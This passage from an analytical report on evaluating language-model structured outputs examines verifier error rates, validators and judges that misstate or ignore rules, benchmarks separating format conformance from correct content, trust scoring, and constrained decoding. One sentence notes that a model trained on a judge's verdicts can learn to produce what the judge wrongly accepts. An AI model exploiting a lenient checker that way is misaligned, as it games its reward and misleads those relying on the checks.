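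*TinyV* (2025) traces most false rejects in maths data to differences in language, formatting and notation, with language the largest cause. Correct answers can take so many forms that it is hard to write a rule for each, so *General-Reasoner* (2025) trained a model to do the comparison. Of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, the trained model accepted 78.7 per cent and a rule-based checker accepted 22.2 per cent. However, Gemini may have misjudged some of these answers, and a checker that accepted everything would have scored 100 per cent.

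Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs, tend to err by accepting wrong programs. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the original tests of a coding benchmark accepted 15.3 per cent of a model's programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although only about half of those programs were found to be wrong on inspection. A handful of unit tests is less strict than the requirement because it leaves most inputs untried. Exact matching tends to err the other way, by rejecting correct answers, because it accepts only one form of the answer.

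### Validators that disagree

Schema validators should be the easiest checks to trust, since a specification defines the correct result. The official JSON Schema Test Suite pairs schemas with pieces of JSON that its maintainers have marked valid or invalid. Geng and colleagues count 45 categories of test, most of them for one keyword or a group of related keywords. The suite has over 6,000 tests across all versions of JSON Schema.

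A system called Bowtie runs the suite automatically on the latest version of each participating validator and publishes the results. *Blaze* (2025), which presents a fast validator, reports that more than 20 validators took part in 2025 and only twelve had a perfect score on the 2020-12 version. The suite doesn't cover every case, and the Blaze developers found errors even in validators that had passed all of it.

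A validator can also accept invalid output when a schema uses a newer version of JSON Schema than the validator supports, because validators generally ignore keywords they do not know. For example, if a schema uses the newer keyword `dependentRequired` to require a currency on any invoice with a discount, an old validator would accept an invoice that has a discount and no currency. Many of the validators that *Validation of Modern JSON Schema* (2023) lists supported only one of two versions of the language.

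The suite concentrates on unusual cases, so a validator's score doesn't estimate r or f for a company's own schemas. A company can get a better estimate by running two independent validators on the same stored outputs and reading the cases where they disagree. This won't reveal errors that both validators make.

### Checks that misstate the rule

Whoever turns a written rule into code can also misread it. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models write such code. The researchers gave 19 models 222 tasks from existing benchmarks, such as handling a bank customer's request or repairing a program. For each task, a model had to write a program that would pass every valid solution and fail every invalid one. The researchers then ran these programs on 4,993 hidden solutions.

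Every model's checks were too strict. Depending on the model, they accepted an average of 21.1 to 70.2 per cent of valid solutions and rejected an average of 79.2 to 96.3 per cent of invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, with r at 0.67 and f at 0.05. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88 to 96 per cent of the false rejects came from checks that failed every solution to their task. For such a check, r and f are both 0, so no correction can recover the true rate.

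In a banking task, for example, Astra wrote a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless query that the task allowed, so its check rejected all nine valid solutions. Astra had tested the check, but its test solution did not use the query, and it never confirmed that a complete valid solution passed. A developer can find many such faults by running a new check on a known correct output, and then on a few others that meet the requirement in different ways.

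Published checks contain mistakes too. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and discarded 45 because the benchmark's checker for those tasks was defective. Most of the 45 came from one benchmark, Terminal-Bench, where a bug in reading test results caused skipped tests to be counted as passes.

### Translating a rule there and back

When a rule becomes a logical formula instead of a program, a solver can help to test the translation. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, proposed a method that needs no reference translation. Take the rule "A manager must approve any discount above 10 per cent, unless the customer has a framework contract." A language model turns it into a formula:

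`(discount > 10 AND NOT contract) ⇒ approved`

A separate model call translates the formula back into English without access to the rule. A third call turns that English into a second formula. The solver Z3 then searches for a case in which the two formulas give different results. If none exists, the formulas are logically equivalent.

If the English version drops the exception for framework contracts, the second formula will lack it too. Z3 will then find a case where the two formulas give different results, namely a 12 per cent discount with a framework contract and no approval. A language model compares all four texts, then finds and repairs the first step that went wrong. The system redoes the later steps and tries again, up to three times.

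Amrollahi and colleagues tested the method on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the state's Parks and Wildlife Code.

| Rules | Translating model | Equivalent before repair | Equivalent after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |

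GPT-5.2 nearly always attributed errors to the first step. When Claude diagnosed them instead, the rates for GPT-5.2's translations rose to 90.7 and 94.7 per cent. The rules that were hard to repair often had nested conditions, exceptions or thresholds that depended on another quantity.

Equivalence is weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because neither of the later steps uses the original rule. If the first formula wrongly contains "at least 10", accurate later steps will reproduce the mistake and the formulas will agree. The round trip can also fail when the first formula is right, as in the example with the dropped exception. Repair doesn't always improve the first formula. In about three quarters of its diagnoses on the traffic rules, Claude located the error in a later step, and repairing that step doesn't change the first formula.

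The equivalence test is still somewhat informative. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate model to compare each original rule with its reconstructed English, and counted "drift" when the two were unrelated or contradictory. After repair, rules that failed the test drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed. About 16 per cent of the passing rules also drifted, but this is not an error rate for the formulas because the comparison model is unreliable on legal text.

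One of the researchers also read 25 rules and their formulas without seeing the verdicts. Of the 14 formulas that had passed, 13 were faithful, and so were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four had only minor faults. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a failed round trip is a reason to reread the formula rather than proof that it is wrong.

### Judges that agree with themselves

Some requirements need a person or a language model to judge them. Model judges are commonly tested by running them repeatedly to see whether their verdicts change. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala) shows that this test establishes little. In the study, four models judged 320 invented performance reviews and career statements, 90 times each. A program then extracted the reason behind each verdict, such as a word count or a quoted phrase, grouped matching reasons, and measured how often the most common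 one appeared.

The verdicts were nearly unanimous, but the consistency of the judge's reasons depended on what it had to find. The most common reason appeared in about 99 per cent of runs for a required phrase, 35 to 83 per cent for subjective instructions, and 19 per cent for a 200-word limit. The judge's word counts differed between runs, but counts such as 185 and 192 are both under the limit, so the verdict stayed the same.

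A verdict can be right even when the reasons given for it vary. For example, two judges can quote different sentences as evidence of an encouraging tone and both be right. A wrong word count is more serious, because it would change the verdict on a text near the limit. Shergadwala measured the judges' stability but not their accuracy, so the study provides neither r nor f.

A model that agrees with its own judgments may still be repeating the same mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something with a given property and then to judge whether it had that property. In a medical test, the models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had identified. This is only an association across ten models, but it counts against using self-agreement in place of labelled data.

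Comparing different models is more informative. Sarkar tried a judge from another model family on the keyword-stuffed promotions that had misled one judge. Agreement between the two on the good-outcomes principle fell to a kappa of 0.16, from 0.49 on ordinary texts, so a firm could have detected the problem without any labels. Agreement is a weaker signal than disagreement, though, because different models can make the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges made such similar errors that they were worth about two independent votes.

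### Judging without the rule

A judge can also reach the right verdict without using the rule. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verdict Without the Rule*, using cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, including data protection, finance and the EU AI Act. Five models read a rule and a case and answered "compliant" or "non-compliant". The researchers then kept the case but deleted the rule, swapped it for one from another area, or negated it by turning "must" into "must not". They counted how often the verdict changed, using up to 200 cases per area.

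| Model | Rule deleted | Rule swapped | Rule negated | Accuracy with the real rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 91.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 90.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 51.1% |

The four general-purpose models were about 90 per cent accurate, yet removing the rule changed fewer than 8 per cent of their verdicts. Llama Guard, a safety classifier the researchers adapted to this task, classified nearly everything as compliant. Its r and f were therefore almost equal, which made its verdicts nearly useless as a check.

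Sadhu and colleagues attribute the low figures more to easy cases than to models ignoring rules in general. If a case describes a company selling medical records without consent, a model can guess the verdict without reading the rule. They therefore looked separately at cases that a model got right with the rule and wrong without it. Each general-purpose model had 94 to 187 such cases, and swapping the rule changed 73 to 78 per cent of the verdicts on them.

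This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the researchers chose these cases for their sensitivity to a change in the rule. Given how often each model answered "compliant", chance alone would have produced changes in 67 to 72 per cent of them. Only Llama 3.1 8B clearly exceeded its chance rate. Negating the rule changed only 33 to 52 per cent of the verdicts in this group, but the group was small, with 31 to 53 cases per model.

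The test also records only whether a verdict changed, not whether it should have. The standard prompt cut each rule off after 300 characters, which may have removed the part that mattered. None of the models tested was a leading one in 2026. The results also depend on the material. On a set of contracts, changing the rule altered 32 per cent of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts. Asking the models to quote the relevant clause first didn't significantly improve any of them, and it made Qwen slightly worse.

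A company faces the greatest risk from a language-model judge when its own rule differs from common practice. If the company lowers the discount that needs approval from 10 to 5 per cent, a programmer can update a coded check by changing one number, but a judge that relies on what usually counts as acceptable may go on passing unapproved discounts of 8 per cent. The company can test for this without labelled data by changing the rule in the judge's prompt and checking whether the verdicts change accordingly.

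### Code or judge?

Code gives the same verdict each time, anyone can read it, and a fault stays fixed once repaired. Its mistakes also tend to follow patterns, such as rejecting every fraction written as a decimal, so a few labelled examples can reveal many errors. Judges can recognise answers in forms no programmer foresaw, and they can assess tone or fairness. Their errors are harder to predict, and many judges err towards accepting answers, but one maths judge in the survey by Gupta and Joshi accepted 2 per cent of incorrect answers and rejected 39 per cent of correct ones.

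A common compromise is to let code decide first and send only its rejections to a judge, an arrangement that *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) studies for maths. It makes sense when code rarely accepts a wrong answer but often rejects a right one. Suppose code has an r of 0.90 and an f of 0.01, and a judge has an r of 0.80 and an f of 0.30. If their errors are independent:

| Arrangement | r | f |
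|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Pass if either accepts | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| Pass only if both accept | 0.72 | 0.003 |

The second look removes most of the false rejects but adds nearly all of the judge's false accepts. It may be worthwhile if a false reject takes a clerk an hour to fix and a false accept does little harm. It is unsuitable if an accepted invoice triggers a payment, or if the company will train a model on the verdicts, since the model can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

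## Outputs that pass the checks and are wrong

Output D of the invoice passed every check but contained a wrong figure. Measuring how often this happens requires comparing each output with a reference answer, which is an answer known or agreed to be right.

Suppose the company runs 1,000 invoices through a model, and a clerk compares the content of every output with the original, ignoring its format. The result might be:

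| | Right content | Wrong content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the formal checks | 760 | 190 | 950 |
| Fails the formal checks | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 790 | 210 | 1,000 |

The conformance rate is 95 per cent. The same table gives three rates that involve content:

| Rate | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-valid rate | 190 of 1,000 | 19% | How many invoices will put wrong data into the accounts without a warning? |
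| Correctness among valid outputs | 760 of 950 | 80% | How far can the company trust an output that has passed? |
| Valid and correct | 760 of 1,000 | 76% | How much of the work does the model finish without help? |

The wrong-valid rate equals the conformance rate minus the share of outputs that are valid and correct. It can rise when formatting improves. If the company repaired the format of the 50 rejected outputs without changing their content, the conformance rate would rise to 100 per cent and the valid-and-correct share to 79 per cent. The wrong-valid rate would also rise, from 19 to 21 per cent, because the 20 outputs that had been wrong in both format and content would now pass the checks.

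Like conformance, correctness can be counted by whole output or by single value.

### Conformance and content on the same outputs

The Structured Output Benchmark scores content as well as conformance. Singh and colleagues gave 21 models a question, a schema and source material, and compared the answers with references that people had written and Gemini 2.5 Flash had helped to check. The sources were 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 document pages and 115 recorded meetings. Every model received the pages and meetings as text transcripts, so the scores don't depend on how well a model processes images or audio.

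The scoring program breaks each answer into single values and gives each value a path, such as `directors.0.nationality` for the nationality of the first director. Let G be the set of paths in the reference and P the set in the model's output. The seven metrics for one output are:

```
JSON pass rate     = 1 if the output parses, is an object or a list,
                     and conforms to the schema; otherwise 0
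value accuracy     = paths in G with exactly the right value / |G|
faithfulness       = average word overlap with the reference, over G
path recall        = |G ∩ P| / |G|
structure coverage = 2 × |G ∩ P| / (|G| + |P|)
type safety        = paths in P with the right JSON type / |P|
perfect response   = 1 if the whole output equals the reference; otherwise 0
```

In one worked example, the reference gives a director's name, the nationality "American" and the fact that he is no longer alive. A model's output matches except that it gives the nationality as "United States". The output gets full marks for pass rate, path recall, structure coverage and type safety, 0.67 for value accuracy, and 0 for perfect response.

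The highest value accuracy was 83.0 per cent on text, 67.2 per cent on page transcripts and 23.7 per cent on meeting transcripts. On text, 19 of the 21 models had pass rates above 94 per cent. Pass rates varied more on the other sources, from 75 to nearly 100 per cent on pages and from 54 to 99 per cent on meetings.

These accuracy figures are not pure measures of content. If an output fails the schema, Singh and colleagues set its value accuracy to zero, even if every value in it is right. The average is therefore the valid-and-correct share, counted by value. Dividing it by the pass rate gives the accuracy among valid outputs, and subtracting it from the pass rate gives the wrong-valid rate by value. Applying this to some of the published results gives:

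| Source and model | Pass rate | Value accuracy | Accuracy among valid outputs | Wrong-valid rate by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, GPT-5.4 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 82.6% | 17.4% |
| Text, GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 85.4% | 14.2% |
| Text, GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8% | 69.3% | 80.8% | 16.5% |
| Pages, Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 67.5% | 32.3% |
| Pages, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6% | 55.9% | 71.1% | 22.7% |
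| Meetings, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | 27.6% | 62.3% |

GPT-OSS-20B came last on text, 13 points behind GPT-5.4, mostly because of formatting failures. Its valid outputs were nearly as accurate as GPT-5.4's. Singh and colleagues conclude from the text scores that 17 to 31 per cent of values are wrong despite valid structure. For GPT-OSS-20B the figure is closer to 17 per cent, because nearly half of its lost score comes from outputs that failed the schema. On pages, Gemma 4 31B led by 11 points in value accuracy, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was more accurate when its output conformed.

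A second adjustment makes value accuracy depend partly on completeness. On text, an output also gets zero for value accuracy if its structure coverage is below 0.95. On pages and meetings, the program instead multiplies the score by (coverage ÷ 0.90)², capped at 1, so an output with a coverage of 0.70 keeps about 60 per cent of its score. Some of the loss on meetings may therefore reflect list items that the model left out or added, rather than wrong values.

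The gap is much wider when whole outputs are counted. GPT-5.4's text outputs conformed to the schema 99.97 per cent of the time, but only 48.6 per cent matched the reference completely. By this strict standard, its wrong-valid rate is about 51 per cent.

### How strict should the comparison be?

An obvious objection is that "United States" is a reasonable answer where the reference has "American", so exact matching exaggerates the errors. Singh and colleagues offer the faithfulness score as a softer measure. It ignores capitals, punctuation and articles and gives partial credit for shared words:

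`overlap = 2 × shared words / (words in reference + words in output)`

"American" and "United States" share no words, so their overlap is 0 and the softer score doesn't help. Applying the formula to two other pairs from the paper shows another problem.

| Reference | Model's answer | Same meaning? | Exact match | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | United States | Yes, in context | 0 | 0 |
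| December 1st | First of December | Yes | 0 | 0.40 |
| 15 to 35 years | 25 to 35 | No | 0 | 0.57 |

The answer with a wrong age scores higher than either harmless rewording because word overlap measures similarity of wording, which one wrong digit barely changes.

Faithfulness, the softer score, gives some idea of how much of the gap between pass rate and value accuracy comes from strict scoring. GPT-5.4 has the highest faithfulness on text, 88.7 per cent, which is 6 points above its value accuracy but still 11 points below its pass rate. On meetings, the best faithfulness is 46.4 per cent, about twice the best value accuracy, so the meeting results depend heavily on which score is used.

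Other features of the benchmark also make models look worse than they are. Correct list items in the wrong order count as errors, which makes sense for the lines of a receipt but not for a set of tasks agreed at a meeting. One published example's schema requires a free-text field called `reasoning`, and two good explanations rarely use the same words. Singh and colleagues estimate that about 3 per cent of the text records still had errors after review. A whole-output score of 48.6 per cent therefore doesn't mean that half of the outputs would mislead a user, although the altered age range shows that some would.

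Interfaze, the company behind the benchmark, includes its own model in the ranking, so it has an interest in the choice of metrics. Interfaze-Beta came sixth of 21 in the paper and is eighth of 29 on Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard*. Its overall value accuracy there has risen from 79.5 to 80.5 per cent, while the scores of the other twenty original models have not changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro now has the best text result, 84.5 per cent, and the best results on pages and meetings are the same as before.

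### When the valid outputs are the easier ones

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) specifies in the schema how to compare each field. An identifier must match exactly, an amount may differ by a small margin, and a language model decides whether two names mean the same thing, so "ABC Corp" can match "ABC Corporation". Using a model as the judge handles rewordings better than word overlap does, but introduces the judge's errors. The scoring also separates omissions, where a model leaves out a value that the document contains, from inventions, where it fills a field that should be empty.

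The benchmark pairs 35 PDF documents with five schemas. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, processed every document. Of the 210 outputs, 107 (51 per cent) conformed to the schema. Of all 18,516 fields, 4.6 per cent passed when those in invalid outputs were counted as failures.

That figure mostly reflects one schema, the one for company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Each filing has 369 fields, and the filings account for 84 per cent of all fields. No model produced a valid output for any of them. Without the filings, 28.0 per cent of fields passed. Of the 103 invalid outputs, 20 were due to Claude's 100-page limit on PDF files rather than to writing errors.

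Ferguson and colleagues report 72.9 per cent accuracy among valid outputs, but warn that accuracy across all outputs might not match this if the invalid ones had their format fixed, because valid outputs tend to come from short, simple tasks. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy among valid outputs, 80.4 per cent, but produced only 13 of them, fewer than any model except Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the 13 came from credit agreements, the easiest kind of document for models that could open them. The same bias may affect the accuracies among valid outputs calculated above from the Structured Output Benchmark.

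The 72.9 per cent also doesn't follow from the published field counts. Of the 1,874 schema fields in the 107 valid outputs, 844 passed, or 45 per cent, so the higher figure must be based on a different way of counting fields or partial credit.

The gap between conformance and correct content was clearest for sports results, where 90 per cent of outputs were valid but only 12.5 per cent of fields passed. This is partly due to the scoring. A schema field can hold a whole list of athletes, and Ferguson and colleagues note that structural differences make a list fail even when most of its values are right. The score therefore understates how useful these outputs would be to a company that wants one athlete's time, but not to one that publishes the full results.

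*ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test of current systems that largely leaves formatting aside and measures how many documents they extract without errors. Its 100 synthetic documents require a system to apply document-specific definitions, read charts or trace diagrams. Values are scored with the method of *ExtractBench* (2026), which is a separate benchmark from the one by Ferguson and colleagues. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 5.5, extracted 61 documents perfectly, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra extracted 59.

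These figures are a poor guide to ordinary paperwork, because the researchers ran pilot systems on each document and made it harder if too many succeeded. The researchers also work for the company that makes LlamaExtract, which is in the ranking and extracted 56 documents perfectly. But the result does show that newer, larger models also produce wrong content.

### Restaurant orders

An error in a restaurant order can reach the kitchen within seconds, while an extraction error may sit in a database until someone notices it. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tests four models on OrderBench, a set of 300 restaurant requests that a model must turn into orders for software to execute. The requests fall into ten equal categories, including removed ingredients, allergies and dishes that the restaurant doesn't sell. Li wrote the requests and their correct answers from templates, so the scores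 don't depend on any model's judgment.

For each request, the model must accept the order, ask for clarification, or reject the request for safety reasons. Semantic success requires the right decision and an exact match on the items, quantities, sizes, changes and stated dietary needs. An unsafe acceptance is an accepted order that conflicts with the customer's allergy or diet, or includes something the restaurant doesn't offer.

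Each model handled every request in two modes. In prompt mode, the prompt contained the schema and asked for JSON. Schema mode used the same prompt, and the provider also enforced the schema.

| Model | Mode | Conforms to the schema | Semantic success | Unsafe acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Prompt | 100.0% | 83.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Schema | 100.0% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | Prompt | 100.0% | 31.3% | 15.0% |
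| Qwen3 30B | Schema | 100.0% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt | 68.7% | 31.7% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Schema | 100.0% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Prompt | 91.7% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Schema | 100.0% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

All four models have a perfect conformance rate in schema mode, but their wrong-valid rates range from 18.7 to 98.0 per cent. A buyer who saw only the conformance rates could not tell the best model from one that gets almost every order wrong.

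Enforcing the schema barely improved the content of the orders. Li compared the two modes request by request and found that the changes in semantic success for GPT-OSS, Qwen and Llama were small enough to be chance. Gemma probably did improve, but only by six orders out of 300. Unsafe acceptances fell significantly for Llama and Gemma. Llama's conformance rose by 31 points, but its success rose by only 4. If all of its successful orders in prompt mode also conformed, its wrong-valid rate rose from 37 to 64 per cent, because the provider had put many wrong orders into a valid form.

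A wrong order is not always dangerous. GPT-OSS in schema mode got 56 orders wrong but made no unsafe acceptances. Nineteen of the 56 came from requests that conflicted with the customer's diet, such as a vegan option with cheese. The model made the wrong decision on at most 4 of the 300 requests, so in at least 15 of those 19 cases it correctly held the order back and failed on another detail, such as how it recorded the dietary need. Those failures would do a restaurant little harm.

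Rules beyond the schema would catch some of the errors. Qwen accepted a classic burger with pineapple, which the menu doesn't offer, and a program can catch this by comparing every addition with the menu. Gemma accepted satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy, and a program with a table of allergens would catch the conflict. But the allergen rule, like the earlier rule about discounts, won't apply if the model leaves the relevant detail out of its output. About 5 per cent of outputs in schema mode had errors in recording allergens.

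Other errors break no general rule that a restaurant could write about orders. One customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado, and Qwen ordered two with avocado. The restaurant sells the bowl both ways and would accept an order for two of either. The order is wrong only because it differs from what the customer said, so the check has to compare the two, or the software has to repeat the order back to the customer.

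Li's error counts allow a rough estimate of how many failures menu and safety rules could catch. On average across the four models in schema mode, 62.5 per cent of orders failed. Unsafe acceptances made up 16.1 per cent of all orders and menu errors 16.2 per cent, with some orders in both groups. Even if rules caught all of these, at least 30 per cent of orders would still be wrong despite being valid and consistent with the menu, or would contain a needless refusal or question.

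Li recommends checking every order against the menu and the safety policy before executing it, and asking the customer when a check fails instead of letting software repair the order. The menu has only seven items and the models are small by current standards, so the percentages don't predict how a real restaurant's system would perform.

### Nearly every field right, half the documents wrong

*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open models, with GPT-4o for comparison, on 995 short messages such as support tickets and equipment loans. GPT-4o first generated the reference data and then wrote the messages from it. The researchers corrected or removed cases where the two did not match.

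They report two scores. One is an F1 score that gives most of its weight to values and partial credit to near misses. The other is a document score:

`document score = (fully correct / all tests) × (1 − failed / all tests)`

"Failed" covers empty, unparseable and badly non-conforming outputs. The formula penalises failures twice, since a failed output already doesn't count as correct. A model with 50 per cent of outputs correct and 10 per cent failed would score 0.45.

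GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.96 but a document score of 0.52, so a model can score almost perfectly by field and still make an error in about half of the documents. Phi-3 3.8B had an F1 of 0.95 but a document score of 0.01. Most outputs from the small Phi-3 models failed outright under this prompt, so the F1 evidently excludes failed outputs. The Structured Output Benchmark would have scored those outputs as zero, so comparing accuracy figures from the two benchmarks would mean comparing accuracy among usable outputs with accuracy over all outputs.

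Tenckhoff and colleagues also compared five ways of asking for JSON. The two best both put the schema and an example in the prompt, and one of them also had the software enforce the schema. The totals for the 22 open models were:

| | Schema in the prompt only | Schema also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 7,791 (35.6%) | 7,646 (34.9%) |
| Usable JSON with at least one fault | 12,502 (57.1%) | 14,226 (65.0%) |
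| Failed | 1,597 (7.3%) | 18 (0.1%) |

Enforcement removed nearly all the failures without producing more correct documents. Repaired failures don't account for all of the change. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, had 433 perfect outputs with the prompt alone and 364 with enforcement. The next section considers whether enforcement damages content. Either way, the company would repair fewer rejected outputs but have more accepted ones to check.

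The faults vary in seriousness. A support ticket includes a free-text description of the problem, and a document counts as not fully correct if its description differs from the expected one, even if it is accurate. The 65 per cent is therefore an upper estimate of the share of documents with an error that matters.

### Looking for errors without a reference answer

A company has no reference answers for new invoices, but it can try to predict which outputs are wrong so that people check those first. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) presents CONSTRUCT, a method that scores each field, and each output as a whole, between 0 and 1.

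CONSTRUCT sends the original prompt, the source document and the output to a language model in five separate calls, using three kinds of question:

- Some calls ask how certain the model is that the whole output is right.
- Some ask for a separate score for every field.
- Some ask the model to list suspect fields before it scores the whole output. The program gives a listed field 0.1 and any other field 0.9.

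The score for a field is the average of its scores from these calls. For the whole output, the program also needs to turn a set of field scores into one number. An ordinary average would hide a single bad field among many good ones, so it uses the harmonic mean. For n fields with scores s₁ to sₙ:

`harmonic mean = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + ... + 1/sₙ)`

In the paper's example, a model reads an invoice for $1,530.00 dated 12 February 2024. It returns the right vendor and currency but the wrong total, 1530.50, and an impossible date, 2024-02-31. The four fields score 0.99, 0.98, 0.16 and 0.03. Their ordinary average is 0.54, which looks tolerable, but their harmonic mean is about 0.10. The program then averages results like this with the whole-output scores, which gives this output a final score of 0.18.

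Code could have caught both of these errors. A full date check would reject 31 February, and a search of the invoice would not find 1530.50. Trust scores are more useful where no such check exists, for instance when a model copies a date from the document into the wrong field.

Goh and Mueller tested the scores on outputs from five models on four datasets. They had found serious errors in the reference answers of existing datasets, so they corrected two datasets and wrote two new ones. The test measured how well each method ranked wrong outputs below right ones. CONSTRUCT ranked whole outputs better than a single model judge or the generating model's own token probabilities in every dataset. For single fields, it also did better than asking a judge about each field separately, which takes many more calls. Both work for Cleanlab, which develops CONSTRUCT, so an independent test would be more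 convincing.

Even with a good ranking, people still need to review outputs. Goh and Mueller describe companies that review the least trustworthy 1 to 5 per cent by hand and automate the rest. In their data, GPT-5 got 97.9 per cent of fields right when extracting personal information, but only 46 per cent of documents had no errors. The highest share of error-free documents for any model and dataset was 77 per cent. At that rate, reviewing 5 per cent of documents could correct at most 5 of every 23 that contain errors, even if the ranking were perfect. The companies would need a much more accurate model, or an easier task, for so little review to be enough.

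To estimate how often its outputs pass the checks but are wrong, a company still needs people to review a random sample, including outputs with high trust scores. It cannot average the trust scores instead, because they are not probabilities of being correct.

### Code that passes its tests

In software, unit tests serve as the formal checks, and a project's maintainers decide whether to accept a change. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how often maintainers' decisions differ from test results. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects in which a program marks a solution as correct if it passes the tests.

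Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. The AI-written changes came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of those human changes, so reviewers do not always agree with a project's earlier decision. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a rate of 34 per cent becomes 50 per cent. After the adjustment, maintainers would still reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Averaged over the models and counting all problems, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test score, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

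The opposite error, in which a valid solution fails the tests, was rare. Maintainers reviewed solutions that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found a valid solution to only one of those problems.

Maintainers rejected changes mainly because they didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or were of poor quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Changes rejected for the first two reasons are wrong in the same sense as an invoice with a false total. Those rejected for poor quality fail requirements that the tests never covered, so the overall rejection rate reflects gaps in the checks as well as wrong content.

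METR thinks better instructions could resolve many of the quality problems, and it does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and revises the change. The maintainers also worked without some of their usual automated tools, and newer models may do better. Still, the study shows that a test score of 60 per cent is a poor estimate of the share of problems a model can solve to a maintainer's satisfaction without feedback.

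## What changes when the schema is enforced during generation

The checks described so far run after a model finishes writing. Constrained decoding applies the schema while the model writes, by blocking every token that would break it. A token is the unit a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. Some commercial providers, including OpenAI, offer constrained decoding, and the open-source engines compared earlier add it to models that a company runs itself.

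### One field, token by token

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary, choosing one, and repeating. Geng and colleagues describe constrained decoding as a loop around this step:

1. The engine updates its record of where the output stands in the schema, for example "inside `total`, before the value".
2. It works out which tokens could come next without breaking the schema.
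3. The model calculates its probabilities, and the engine sets those of all other tokens to zero.
4. The program chooses one of the remaining tokens and adds it to the output.
5. The loop starts again, until the program chooses the marker that ends the output.

Suppose a model has written `{"lines": [120, 80], "total":` and the schema requires a number next. The probabilities below are invented, and each number is assumed to be one token.

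| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| A quotation mark, which starts the string "200" | 40% | 0% |
| 200 | 45% | 75% |
| 210 | 15% | 25% |

The mask removes the quotation mark because a string would break the schema. Both numbers stay because the schema accepts either, and they keep their ratio of three to one. Over many such invoices, the rates would change as follows:

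| | Schema not enforced | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Conforms to the schema | 60% | 100% |
| Conforms and has the right total | 45% | 75% |
| Conforms and has a wrong total | 15% | 25% |
| Has the right total in any format | 85% | 75% |

The company gets more outputs it can use and more wrong totals that no schema check will catch. Accuracy rises or falls depending on whether the scorer gives credit for the string "200". Much of the disagreement among the studies below comes from this scoring choice.

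Masking also differs from generating many outputs and keeping only those that conform. Suppose the schema permits only "USD" and "EUR", and without a mask the model would write "US Dollar" 57 per cent of the time, "USD" 3 per cent and "EUR" 40 per cent. Among the outputs that conform, 93 per cent would be "EUR". With a mask, the model would still start with "US" 60 per cent of the time and then have to finish with "D", so 60 per cent of its outputs would be "USD". Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, explain that the mask considers only the next token, and that researchers have developed sampling methods to approximate the distribution among conforming outputs. On a dollar invoice the mask would do better, so neither method is always more accurate.

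Computing a mask for every token takes time, but an engine can save time where the schema permits only one continuation, such as a required field name, by writing it without running the model. On the easier GitHub schemas, Geng and colleagues measured a median of about 7 milliseconds per token with Guidance, which uses this shortcut, compared with 16 without an engine and 40 with Outlines.

### What a rate near 100 per cent measures

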